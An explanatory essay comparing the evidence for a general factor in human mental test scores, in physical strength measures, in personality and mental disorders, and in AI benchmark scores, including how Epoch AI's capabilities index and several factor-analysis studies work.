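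Their method could have revealed tests that didn't correlate or that fell into unrelated clusters, but it almost never did. Some of the data came from researchers who doubt that g exists or matters much, including Robert Sternberg, who argues for separate practical and creative abilities. In notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2019), Warne calls these data particularly strong evidence for g, because sceptics would be the most likely to include tests that split it into unrelated factors.

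The method was much worse at distinguishing a general ability from other sources of positive correlations. When the first round yields two positively correlated factors, a second round can always put a single factor above them. So the 23 samples that needed a second round show little more than that their factors correlated. Warne and Burningham also didn't compare g with rival models, because the original researchers had rarely reported enough about their tests to build any.

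The size of a factor can be misleading here too. The strongest factor accounted for 86.3% of the variance, but it came from only four tests, three of them written and verbal. Nearly two thirds of the samples consisted mainly of people under 18, and where school attendance varies, differences in schooling alone could raise or lower all of a child's scores together. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*, adds that most of the tests were standard intelligence measures, and that even if every data set contains a general factor, it may not be the same one. To check whether it is, researchers would need people from each country to take several test batteries, as the Minnesota twins did.

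Pluck and Cerone (2021) gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador for *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. If the tests had been unrelated, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 36 quadrillion. They found one factor, and tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words correctly, had particularly high loadings on it.

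The result can't establish what causes the correlations, because scores would also correlate if tests drew on many overlapping processes or if abilities helped one another grow. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make this objection in the title of their paper, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

### Did psychologists choose the tests because they correlate?

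Shalizi objects that the positive manifold may reveal more about test design than about minds. Someone who designs an intelligence test has good reason to drop a part that correlates with none of the others, which could leave only correlated tests. The objection is serious because most of the data above come from commercial or standard tests.

The objection that test designers choose tasks that correlate doesn't apply to Spearman's school subjects, which teachers had chosen long before he proposed g. It is also hard to reconcile with results from a deliberately varied set of tasks. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task...*, used 62 different tasks and found that 1,847 of the 1,891 correlations (98%) were positive. The average was 0.41. The 44 negative correlations averaged only −0.07, and many may be noise, since each participant did only a handful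 of the tasks. Even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

The first principal component of those 62 tasks accounts for 45% of the variance. Using only a few tests inflates this share, but with 62 the inflation almost disappears. If every pair of 62 tests correlated at exactly 0.41, the share would be 42%.

Selection probably raises the average correlation, but it could hardly make 98% of the correlations positive if mental abilities often traded off against one another. The harder problem is that nobody can list all mental skills and draw a random sample from them. Nearly all the tasks have right answers and fit into a testing session. They rarely include comforting a friend, running a farm or telling a good joke, so we can't learn much about those skills from the correlations.

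### Separate abilities

Some psychologists looked for independent mental abilities. Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in 1938, including number, memory and spatial skill, and initially treated them as unrelated. He later allowed them to correlate, which let other analysts reintroduce a general factor based on those correlations. Joy Paul Guilford proposed a scheme of 150 abilities.

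Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, from 1983, relies on a different kind of evidence, such as brain injuries that destroy one skill and spare another. Those cases are good evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs, but they don't conflict with positive correlations across people. A car's brakes can fail while its engine runs perfectly, and expensive cars may still tend to have both better brakes and better engines. Gardner counts musical ability as a separate intelligence, yet among Spearman's boys it correlated with every school subject at between 0.51 and 0.63. (The person who ranked the boys for music may have known which of them were clever, so the true figures could be lower.)

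Critics of g have a stronger case when it comes to the skills at the bottom of the list. The dot-tracing test, for example, has a loading of 0.31, so g accounts for only about 10% of the variance in people's scores on it. Two tests with such loadings would correlate at only about 0.1 if g were all they shared. An IQ score is therefore a poor substitute for directly testing how good a person is at such a task.

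### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman found that test scores correlated less among typical children than among children with special educational needs (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025, *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*). Psychologists call this pattern his "law of diminishing returns". If it holds, one number summarises a high scorer's abilities less well than a low scorer's.

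*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided them into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and examined their results on seven other tests. The first principal component of those seven tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers, which corresponds to typical correlations between tests of about 0.34 and 0.26. The gap was similar when the researchers divided the children by spatial or numerical ability.

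Most reviews support the law that mental test scores correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that both correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants, and these studies mostly supported the law. More recently, *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* analyzed data from 42,207 German children and adolescents. It also found that loadings declined with ability, though the size of the decline differed between families of tests.

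Individual studies are less consistent than the averages suggest. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the studies in Blum and Holling's review directly confirmed the law. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) reports on British twins tested at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the low-ability group at every age, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, and mainly in girls.

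Faults in the tests could also produce the weaker correlations among high scorers that the law describes. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected that the supporting studies tended to use tests that distinguished poorly between high scorers. If most high scorers get nearly everything right, the small differences between their scores are largely luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another.

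*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) showed by simulation that illness, low motivation or confusion about language could also make test scores correlate more strongly among low scorers. Someone who is ill or not trying does badly on every test, so such people are more common among low scorers. Differences in how ill or unmotivated they are then make all their scores rise and fall together.

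The law is probably true of the tests in common use. Recent studies let the loadings vary smoothly with ability, so the results don't depend on where a researcher splits the sample. They also use the large representative samples that test publishers recruit to set the scoring. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 4,129 Germans who had taken the Wechsler tests and found weaker loadings at higher ability at all ages, with the largest effects in young adults. But representative samples also include people who are ill or not trying, so Sorjonen and Melin's explanation remains possible.

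Results on age are less settled. Blum and Holling found that g loadings rise with age. Bardach and colleagues followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found that g loadings stayed about the same, while most loadings on specific abilities grew. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in the German data, g weakened in early childhood, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and then weakened again until about age sixty.

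Breit and colleagues recommend that psychologists adjust the margin of error on an IQ score for the person's age and ability, with wider margins for high scorers. A single score is least informative about very able people, who are often the ones people most want to rank. Garry Kasparov's combination of a world chess title and an IQ of 135 may be less odd than we would expect from correlations in the whole population.

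## Correlations among measures of strength and other traits

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that mental abilities correlate with each other about as closely as physical ones do, citing correlations of 0.72 between the verbal and maths sections of the SAT and 0.76 between grip strength in the two hands. If we pick two people at random, whoever does better on the verbal section also does better in maths about 76% of the time, and whoever has the stronger dominant hand also has the stronger other hand about 77% of the time. These figures support Alexander's comparison only if the two hands differ from each other as much as reading differs from algebra.

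### The SAT sections and the two hands

The SAT figure is close to one from the College Board, which runs the test. *Validity of the SAT® for Predicting First-Year Grades* (Beard and Marini, 2018) uses data from 221,485 first-year students at 162 American colleges to estimate a correlation of 0.73 between the critical reading and maths sections for a wider group of test-takers. Among students at the same college, the observed correlation was 0.51, which corresponds to the same student scoring higher on both sections in 67% of random pairs.

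The gap comes from restriction of range, because colleges select on SAT scores. A college that looks at the total score also admits some people whose strong reading makes up for weak maths, and others with the reverse, which lowers the correlation further. Beard and Marini applied a standard correction for this. Alexander's 0.72 is therefore reasonable for American teenagers who plan to go to college, but too high for students at the same college.

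A correlation of 0.76 is low for grip strength in the two hands. *A GWAS for grip strength in cohorts of children*, a search for genetic variants related to grip, reports 0.92 among about 5,500 British children and 0.87 among about 1,200 young Australians. *Handgrip Maximal Voluntary Isometric Contraction Does Not Correlate with Thenar Motor Unit Number Estimation* reports 0.945 for 69 healthy people. At a correlation of 0.92, if two people are picked at random, the one with the stronger right hand also has the stronger left hand 87% of the time.

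We should expect a high figure, because squeezing the same device with the other hand is close to taking the same test twice. The nearest equivalent in the SAT is its reading and writing sections, which correlated at 0.85 after the same correction. Reading and maths are less alike, though perhaps not by much. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that both are written tests that rely on language. Its author imagines a "football quotient" with a written part and a physical part, and guesses that GPT-4 would do very well on the first and be disqualified from the second.

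The objection is fair for the SAT. But the Wechsler test covers a wider range of tasks, including puzzles with blocks and pictures, and scores on its parts still correlated at 0.42 on average in the Scottish sample. The comparable physical figure is the correlation between grip strength and the strength of the legs, back or trunk.

### Grip against the legs and trunk

Doctors would like to know whether a grip test, which takes seconds and needs only a cheap device, can be used to estimate whole-body strength. Richard Bohannon, a physical therapist, measured grip and knee extension (straightening the leg against resistance) in 164 adults aged 18 to 85 and found that both loaded on one component. *Characterization of Isometric Limb Muscle Strength of Older Adults* covers 13 muscle actions in 156 healthy people aged 50 to 79. Every pair of actions correlated positively, with correlations from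 0.51 to 0.97, and every action loaded highly on the first component. After rotation, arm and leg actions loaded on separate components. Eight strength tests in a sample of older women gave similar results. The tests had loadings of 0.72 to 0.92 on a common factor, and correlations were higher between tests of the same joint or movement.

Other samples show weaker correlations. Grip and thigh strength correlated at only 0.44 in *Muscle strength, functional endurance, and health-related quality of life in active older female golfers*. The reported p value implies a sample of roughly 28 women, so the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.7. Alonso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *Association between handgrip strength, balance, and knee flexion/extension strength in older adults*, tested 110 inactive women with an average age of 67 and found a moderate correlation between grip and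 knee strength. They adjusted knee strength for body weight by dividing one by the other but did not adjust grip strength, which probably lowered the correlation. They also cite an earlier study that found only a weak correlation in people who averaged 83 years old and had various illnesses.

*Beyond Handgrip* compares the trunk strength of older Brazilian women with weaker and stronger grips. Those whose grip was below 16 kg averaged 43.7 kg in a test of hip extension, while those with a stronger grip averaged 59.1 kg. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, a random woman from the stronger-grip group would outscore a random woman from the weaker-grip group about 79% of the time.

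Alonso and colleagues conclude that clinics could use grip strength as a proxy for overall strength when screening older women. Bohannon reviewed 25 studies and warned against judging the whole body by grip. Both can be right, because a clinic wants to find patients who are much weaker than average, and a moderate correlation is often good enough for that. It is less useful for comparing two rowers of similar ability, so a coach choosing between them should test their legs.

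### Several kinds of strength

The studies described so far mostly asked people to push or pull as hard as they could. Fleishman, Kremer and Shoup (1961), in *The Dimensions of Physical Fitness*, used a much wider set of tasks. In the summer of 1959 they gave 30 tests to 201 recruits at a US Navy training centre in Illinois. The recruits did chin-ups and push-ups, threw a medicine ball, ran sprints, squeezed a grip meter and climbed a rope without using their legs. The researchers tried to stop technique from affecting the scores, for example by having the recruits keep their hands at their sides during the vertical jump.

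Fleishman and colleagues found three main kinds of strength:

- Dynamic strength is the ability to move or support one's own body repeatedly or for a long time. Chin-ups had the highest loading, 0.81.
- Static strength is the maximum force a person can exert on an outside object. Grip loaded at 0.72 and pulling a handle with one arm at 0.71.
- Explosive strength is the ability to put out a lot of energy in one burst. A shuttle run loaded at 0.77 and a standing long jump at 0.66.

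Three factors each extended across several muscle groups, and a smaller one covered the trunk muscles. The researchers had also thought endurance might be a separate factor, but a test of how many chin-ups people could do in 20 seconds measured nearly the same thing as a test of how many they could do before exhaustion.

They concluded that there is no general strength factor, because the correlations between tests "are not uniformly high". This standard is too strict, since the correlations between mental tests aren't uniformly high either. Their rotation method, varimax, also favors factors with a few high loadings and many near zero, so it tends to split up any general factor. Before rotation, all 30 tests loaded in the same direction on the first factor, with shorter race times counted as better results. The loadings imply that this factor accounted for about 30% of the variance in the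 tests, compared with about 43% for a single factor in the Wechsler table.

Whether to speak of one strength or several is therefore partly a choice about rotation, as it is with mental abilities. The choice doesn't change the correlations, which we can estimate by multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products. The estimate is about −0.09 for the recruits' bent-arm hang (holding a chin-up position) and trunk pull (leaning forward against a strap). So the recruits' tests fell slightly short of a positive manifold, whereas the lowest correlation in the Wechsler table was 0.14.

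Correlations are weaker in an even broader mix of physical tests. *Development and validation of the Physical Capacity Score (PiC)* (2026) reports on 812 people who took six tests: grip, power in standing up from a chair, aerobic fitness, flexibility, balance on one leg and finger tapping. The first component accounted for 31% of the variance, compared with the roughly 17% expected if the tests were unrelated. A share of 31% corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.17. Grip correlated at 0.13 with flexibility and 0.14 with finger tapping.

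This table compares grip with several other measures. The recruits' figures are estimates from the factor loadings.

| Measure compared with grip | People | Correlation | Random pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip in the other hand | 69 healthy people | 0.945 | 89% |
| Pulling a handle with one arm | Navy recruits | 0.53 | 68% |
| Thigh strength | Older women golfers | 0.44 | 65% |
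| Leaning forward against a strap | Navy recruits | 0.41 | 63% |
| Power in standing up from a chair | 812 people | 0.33 | 61% |
| 50-yard sprint | Navy recruits | 0.12 | 54% |
| Chin-ups | Navy recruits | 0.06 | 52% |

Alexander said people should give up the word "strength" if grip had nothing to do with arm strength. Among these recruits, grip barely correlated with chin-ups, which take a great deal of arm strength, but it predicted pulling force fairly well. English speakers would still call someone strong for either, so the word covers abilities that are less closely correlated than the two-hand figure suggests. His comparison supports the concept of intelligence more strongly than he needed, because the parts of an intelligence test correlate about as well as different kinds of maximum force do, and better than strength tests in general.

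### Age, sex and body size

The highest correlations between different muscles came from samples that mixed very different people. Bohannon's 164 adults, for example, ranged from teenagers to people in their eighties. Muscles throughout the body weaken with age, so a wide age range makes any two muscles look more closely related.

Body size has a similar effect. *Grip strength measured by high precision dynamometry in healthy subjects* covers people from 5 to 80 years old. Their grip strength correlated at 0.88 with hand circumference, 0.81 with height and 0.74 with weight. Two strength tests that each correlated at 0.81 with height, and had nothing else in common, would still correlate with each other at 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.65. If the two tests had only hand circumference in common, and each correlated with it as strongly as grip did, they would correlate at 0.78, slightly more than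 Alexander's figure for the two hands.

Mixing the sexes also raises correlations. If two tests already correlate at r within each of two equally large groups, and the groups' averages differ by D standard deviations on both tests, the pooled correlation is

(r + D²/4)/(1 + D²/4)

If grip and thigh strength correlate at 0.44 among women and also among men, and men average two standard deviations higher on both, the correlation for men and women combined would be 0.72. This would match the SAT figure, although combining the groups would not make any person's strength more uniform.

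Age explains very little of the correlation between children's left-hand and right-hand grip strength. In both groups in the genetic study, grip strength correlated with age at 0.14 or less, and in the British group the correlation between hands is 0.92 after adjusting both scores for age. But that figure combines boys and girls, and boys scored higher, so the sex difference may explain some of the correlation.

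Holding body size constant doesn't always lower a correlation. The navy recruits were nearly all about 18 years old, but they still differed in weight, with a standard deviation of about 20 pounds. Heavier recruits tended to have a stronger grip, with an implied correlation of 0.46, and to do fewer chin-ups, at −0.42, because they had more to lift. Weight therefore hid a link between the two tests. To remove its influence, we calculate

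(r₁₂ − r₁w r₂w)/√((1 − r₁w²)(1 − r₂w²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁w and r₂w are their correlations with weight. This raises the correlation between grip and chin-ups from 0.06 to about 0.3. For grip and the arm pull, which both favour heavier people, the same calculation lowers it from 0.53 to about 0.4. Among recruits of equal weight, in other words, the different kinds of strength would look more alike.

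Fleishman and colleagues noticed that weight helped on some fitness tests and hurt on others, so they argued against adjusting scores with a single size classification. The high correlations from mixed samples are relevant to Alexander's comparison of Mike Tyson with his grandmother, but a comparison of two men of the same age and size should use correlations with differences in age, sex and size removed. SAT takers are mostly close in age, so the 0.73 correlation between their scores owes little to the mixing of ages that raises the correlation between grip and knee strength. Mixing AI models with different release dates raises correlations in much the same way.

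### Training and causes

We can't infer from these correlations whether making one muscle stronger would strengthen the others. Arm and leg strength could be correlated just because athletes train both.

Strength training mostly affects the muscles that do the work, so doing only leg presses shouldn't improve someone's grip much. But Fleishman and colleagues mention experiments in which people exercised one arm for a long time and the other arm became somewhat stronger. They took this as support for "central" causes of strength, such as the nervous system or the heart and circulation, which might also explain why their three main factors extended across different muscle groups. This is a modest kind of generality, since an effect on the matching muscle of the other arm doesn't imply that arm exercises strengthen the legs.

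Testosterone and ageing affect muscles throughout the body, so a person's muscles can share important causes even if most training strengthens only the muscles it uses. Calling someone strong doesn't imply that bicep curls would improve their sprinting. Similarly, "intelligence" could still be a good summary if practising one mental task didn't improve performance on others, although that would be evidence against the idea that practice raises a single general ability.

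It is also easy to guess wrong about the shared cause of a correlation, even a nearly perfect one. In the 69 people whose right and left grip strength correlated at 0.945, researchers estimated how many working nerve cells supplied the muscles at the base of the right thumb. These estimates had almost no correlation with right-hand grip strength (0.028), though it seems plausible that people with more of these cells would squeeze harder. Noise in the estimates can't explain this, since repeated estimates correlated at 0.93. Much of the force of a grip comes from muscles in the forearm, so nerve-cell counts for those muscles might have correlated better with grip strength.

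### Personality and mental illness

The positive manifold among mental tests would be less interesting if almost any set of human traits produced one. In a counterexample from the Navy data, Fleishman and colleagues found no relationship between recruits' physical strength and their scores on the General Classification Test, which the Navy used as a measure of general intelligence.

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Many of the correlations between these traits are weak, so how talkative someone is is a poor guide to whether they pay their bills on time. The correlations are weak partly because psychologists designed the questionnaires around dimensions that overlapped as little as possible. Shalizi argues that the designers of intelligence tests had reason to do the opposite and prefer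 tests that overlap.

The sign of a correlation also means less for personality traits than for abilities. A maths test has right answers, so everyone agrees which end of the scale is high. Neuroticism correlates negatively with conscientiousness, but if we reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability, the correlation becomes positive. A few such reversals can make all the correlations positive in some mixed tables, but not in others. Reversing one of three traits flips the sign of two of the three correlations between them, so the product of all three keeps its sign. If that product is negative, no set of reversals can make all three correlations positive.

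If neuroticism is scored in reverse, as emotional stability, the desirable ends of the five traits are somewhat correlated. In 2007 the psychologist Janek Musek proposed a general factor of personality, which he called the "Big One". Supporters think it reflects something real, such as social effectiveness. Critics think it largely reflects how favourably people describe themselves, since someone who wants to look good will claim to be calm, friendly, organised and curious all at once. The factor tends to shrink when different people rate different traits, so that no single rater's generosity can raise all the scores. This suggests that rating habits account for much of it. Mental tests are less exposed to this problem because they score performance, such as repeating a string of digits backwards, rather than how people describe themselves.

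Correlations among mental disorders are stronger, and the dispute about them is just as unresolved. People with one disorder are more likely than others to have a second, and this holds for conditions as different as depression, alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. In 2014 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues analysed the disorders of about a thousand New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since birth. They proposed a general factor and named it p, by analogy with g.

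Psychologists still disagree about what p is. It could be an inherited vulnerability to many disorders, a tendency to strong negative emotions, or just a measure of how badly someone is doing overall. There may also be no shared vulnerability, and problems may instead cause one another, as when insomnia leads to low mood and low mood leads to drinking. Diagnostic rules contribute as well, because one symptom can count towards two diagnoses, as poor sleep does for depression and generalised anxiety disorder. All of these would make disorders correlate positively, but they would call for different treatments. Treating insomnia might prevent one patient's drinking and have no effect on another's, even if both had the same score on p.

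## Correlations among AI benchmark scores

Researchers look for a positive manifold among AI systems by substituting models for people and benchmarks for tests. Each row of the data is a model, each column is a benchmark, and the calculations are the same as for schoolchildren or navy recruits.

With AI models, though, it is often unclear whether two models should count as separate test-takers. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish it under a new name, and fifty such variants add little more information than one. Models also don't get tired. A person might answer forty questions in one test, while a model can answer ten thousand, so luck on single questions affects its score much less.

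### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from a public collection called HELM. The correlations were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors seemed to describe the scores best:

- Comprehension covers tasks such as summarising an article or answering questions about a passage.
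- Reasoning covers mathematical problems and abstract patterns.
- Language modelling is the ability to predict the next piece of a text, such as a tweet.

Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". Some support for this came from models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests. These models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which makes sense because the training shifts a model away from simply continuing a text.

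But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. Burnell and colleagues also report that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which they had expected with so few language models.

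Their data contain a large general dimension too. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance, compared with 48% in the Wechsler table. The three factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. If we put a general factor above them, as Carroll did with human abilities, comprehension loads on it at about 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43.

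Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering program, then treated models of the same size with similar names as copies, which left 591 models. Less strict filtering, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

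All 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller group factor covered the reading and knowledge tests. A test that mixed algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96.

Many of the 12 tests were similar. Nine took their questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, about what we would expect from giving the same test twice. No test covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. Shalizi suspects psychologists of selecting whole tests because they correlate positively with one another. Dropping questions is a milder form of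 selection, and probably had little effect on the correlations between tests.

Larger models did better in both studies. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters (the adjustable values in its network). The gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark data is largely a proxy for model size.

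### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". Gignac had argued in an earlier paper that intelligence is the capacity to complete novel tasks, and it is hard to know which tasks are novel for a language model. Its training text may include textbooks, old exams and sometimes the test questions. A high score might therefore reflect achievement, or what the model has learned, rather than its ability to handle new tasks.

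Correlations among benchmark scores can't establish whether some models have more general ability or have only trained on more material. A student who has read more textbooks will do better in history, biology and law, and so will a model that has trained on more of them. Both explanations predict that scores on different benchmarks will all correlate positively (a "positive manifold") and that a single general factor will account for much of the variation in scores.

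Psychologists had a similar argument in 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two champions. Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had designed Watson for that game. He proposed that experts on human intelligence write new IQ tests, and that the computer take them without any data or algorithms added for the tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether language models meet this standard, but they think the models may partly do so because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks.

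A factor that reflects only achievement can still summarize scores and show which of two models is better at exam questions, but it is worse at predicting how they would do on a task unlike anything in their training.

### Newer benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into the categories maths, coding, reasoning and other. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the models' order on each benchmark. This avoids a problem with raw scores, which bunch together when a benchmark is too easy or too hard. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

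If abilities follow a joint normal distribution, two benchmarks from the same category rank a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for two benchmarks from different categories. A model's rank on a maths benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark would.

The individual correlations are much less certain than the medians. Some pairs of benchmarks may have shared only five models, and two unrelated benchmarks compared on five models have a 12% chance of a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. Epoch AI warns that mixing old and new models inflates the correlations between benchmarks that cover many years.

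Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a separate principal component analysis of benchmark scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had the largest weight.

The second component was only borderline significant. Its positive weights were mostly on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and its negative weights were on understanding images and video and on very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so the component probably reflects its priorities. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence that models are good at many things because developers work on each of them (a "contingent"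 pattern) rather than because of one underlying ability (a "deep" one).

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger general factor in published results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks of science, coding, mathematics and other skills. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94.

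They then gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles. Another required the model to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already shown to be empty. The third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, required the model to work out a sorting rule that changed without warning. Average performance on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average performance on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.97.

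Raven's puzzles in picture form were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with general performance, even though the test is known as a measure of g in people. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people average 81%. The pictures probably tested the models' vision as much as their reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models sometimes invented visual details.

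### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together, it should be possible to give each model a single score. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, and some are much harder than others, so Epoch AI can't simply average the results. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

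*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with abilities of 130, 150 and 160 should score 27%, 73% and 88%. If the slope is 0.3, a model at 130 should score only 5% and one at 150 should score 95%. A steep benchmark separates models very well when their abilities are near its difficulty, but barely distinguishes between two models that are both far above it or both far below it.

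None of these values is known in advance, so a computer estimates them all together by searching for the combination that best matches the observed scores. Models tested on several benchmarks show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. If one model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and others show a similar drop, the new benchmark must be harder. A model tested only on new benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as one tested only on old ones.

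The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A model's index can shift slightly when new data are added, even if its own results haven't changed.

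The formula assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which the paper says is "of course not the case". Evidence for a general factor therefore has to come from how closely real scores match the formula's predictions, rather than from the existence of the index. Epoch AI reports a very good match. Departures from the curve can also be informative. For example, a model with an overall index of 155 might perform like a 160 on maths benchmarks. A highly specialised model can have a low index and still be excellent in its own field.

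### Why studies find one, two, three or eight factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including everyday language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. This seems to contradict the studies that found a single factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variance |
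|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 group | 66% for the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | At least 85% for all eight |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding which factors to keep. A factor's eigenvalue is its size, measured as the number of tests' worth of variance it explains. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors together to explain at least 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are many tests and few test-takers. If 60 models took 44 unrelated tests, chance would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Fewer spurious factors pass when some real ones are strong, but the rule still tends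 to keep too many.

Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which compares each factor with the largest ones in random data of the same shape. *AGC-Bench* (2026) applied this method to 83 models' scores on six kinds of creative task. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 4.89 and explained 81.5% of the variance. In 95% of 1,000 random tables, the largest eigenvalue was no more than 1.53, so the first factor is far too large to be chance. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which weighs how well a factor model fits against how many factors it needs.

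Researchers also decide whether factors may correlate. Burnell and colleagues allowed correlations, so some of the general dimension appeared as correlations between their three factors. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated, so a general ability couldn't appear as a correlation between skills, and its variance had to go into the skills themselves.

The eight factors in Maimon and colleagues' analysis are fairly stable. When they removed 30% of the models, each factor turned by less than 14 degrees, where 0 means identical and 90 means unrelated. But they don't claim that eight is the one correct number, and some of the factors are only weakly tied to the tasks. The highest positive loading is only 0.33 on the instruction-following factor and 0.38 on social and ethical judgement. A single score can still be useful even if skills are separate. For 13 models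 that also appeared on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the average of the task scores correlated with the models' ratings at about 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the average of the eight skill scores.

The choice of tests affects the number of factors as much as the rule does. If a study has only one test of reading long documents, anything particular to that skill counts as specific to the test. If it has several, the skill becomes a factor. Maimon and colleagues had eight tasks of this kind, all with loadings of 0.79 or more on one factor.

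Adding or removing a few models can also make a factor appear or disappear. Burnell and colleagues might not have found a separate reasoning factor without the two InstructGPT models, and Epoch AI's second component would probably be weaker without Claude. Maimon and colleagues included both commercial chatbots and small open models, some with an older design, and scores on different skills can diverge more in such a mixed group.

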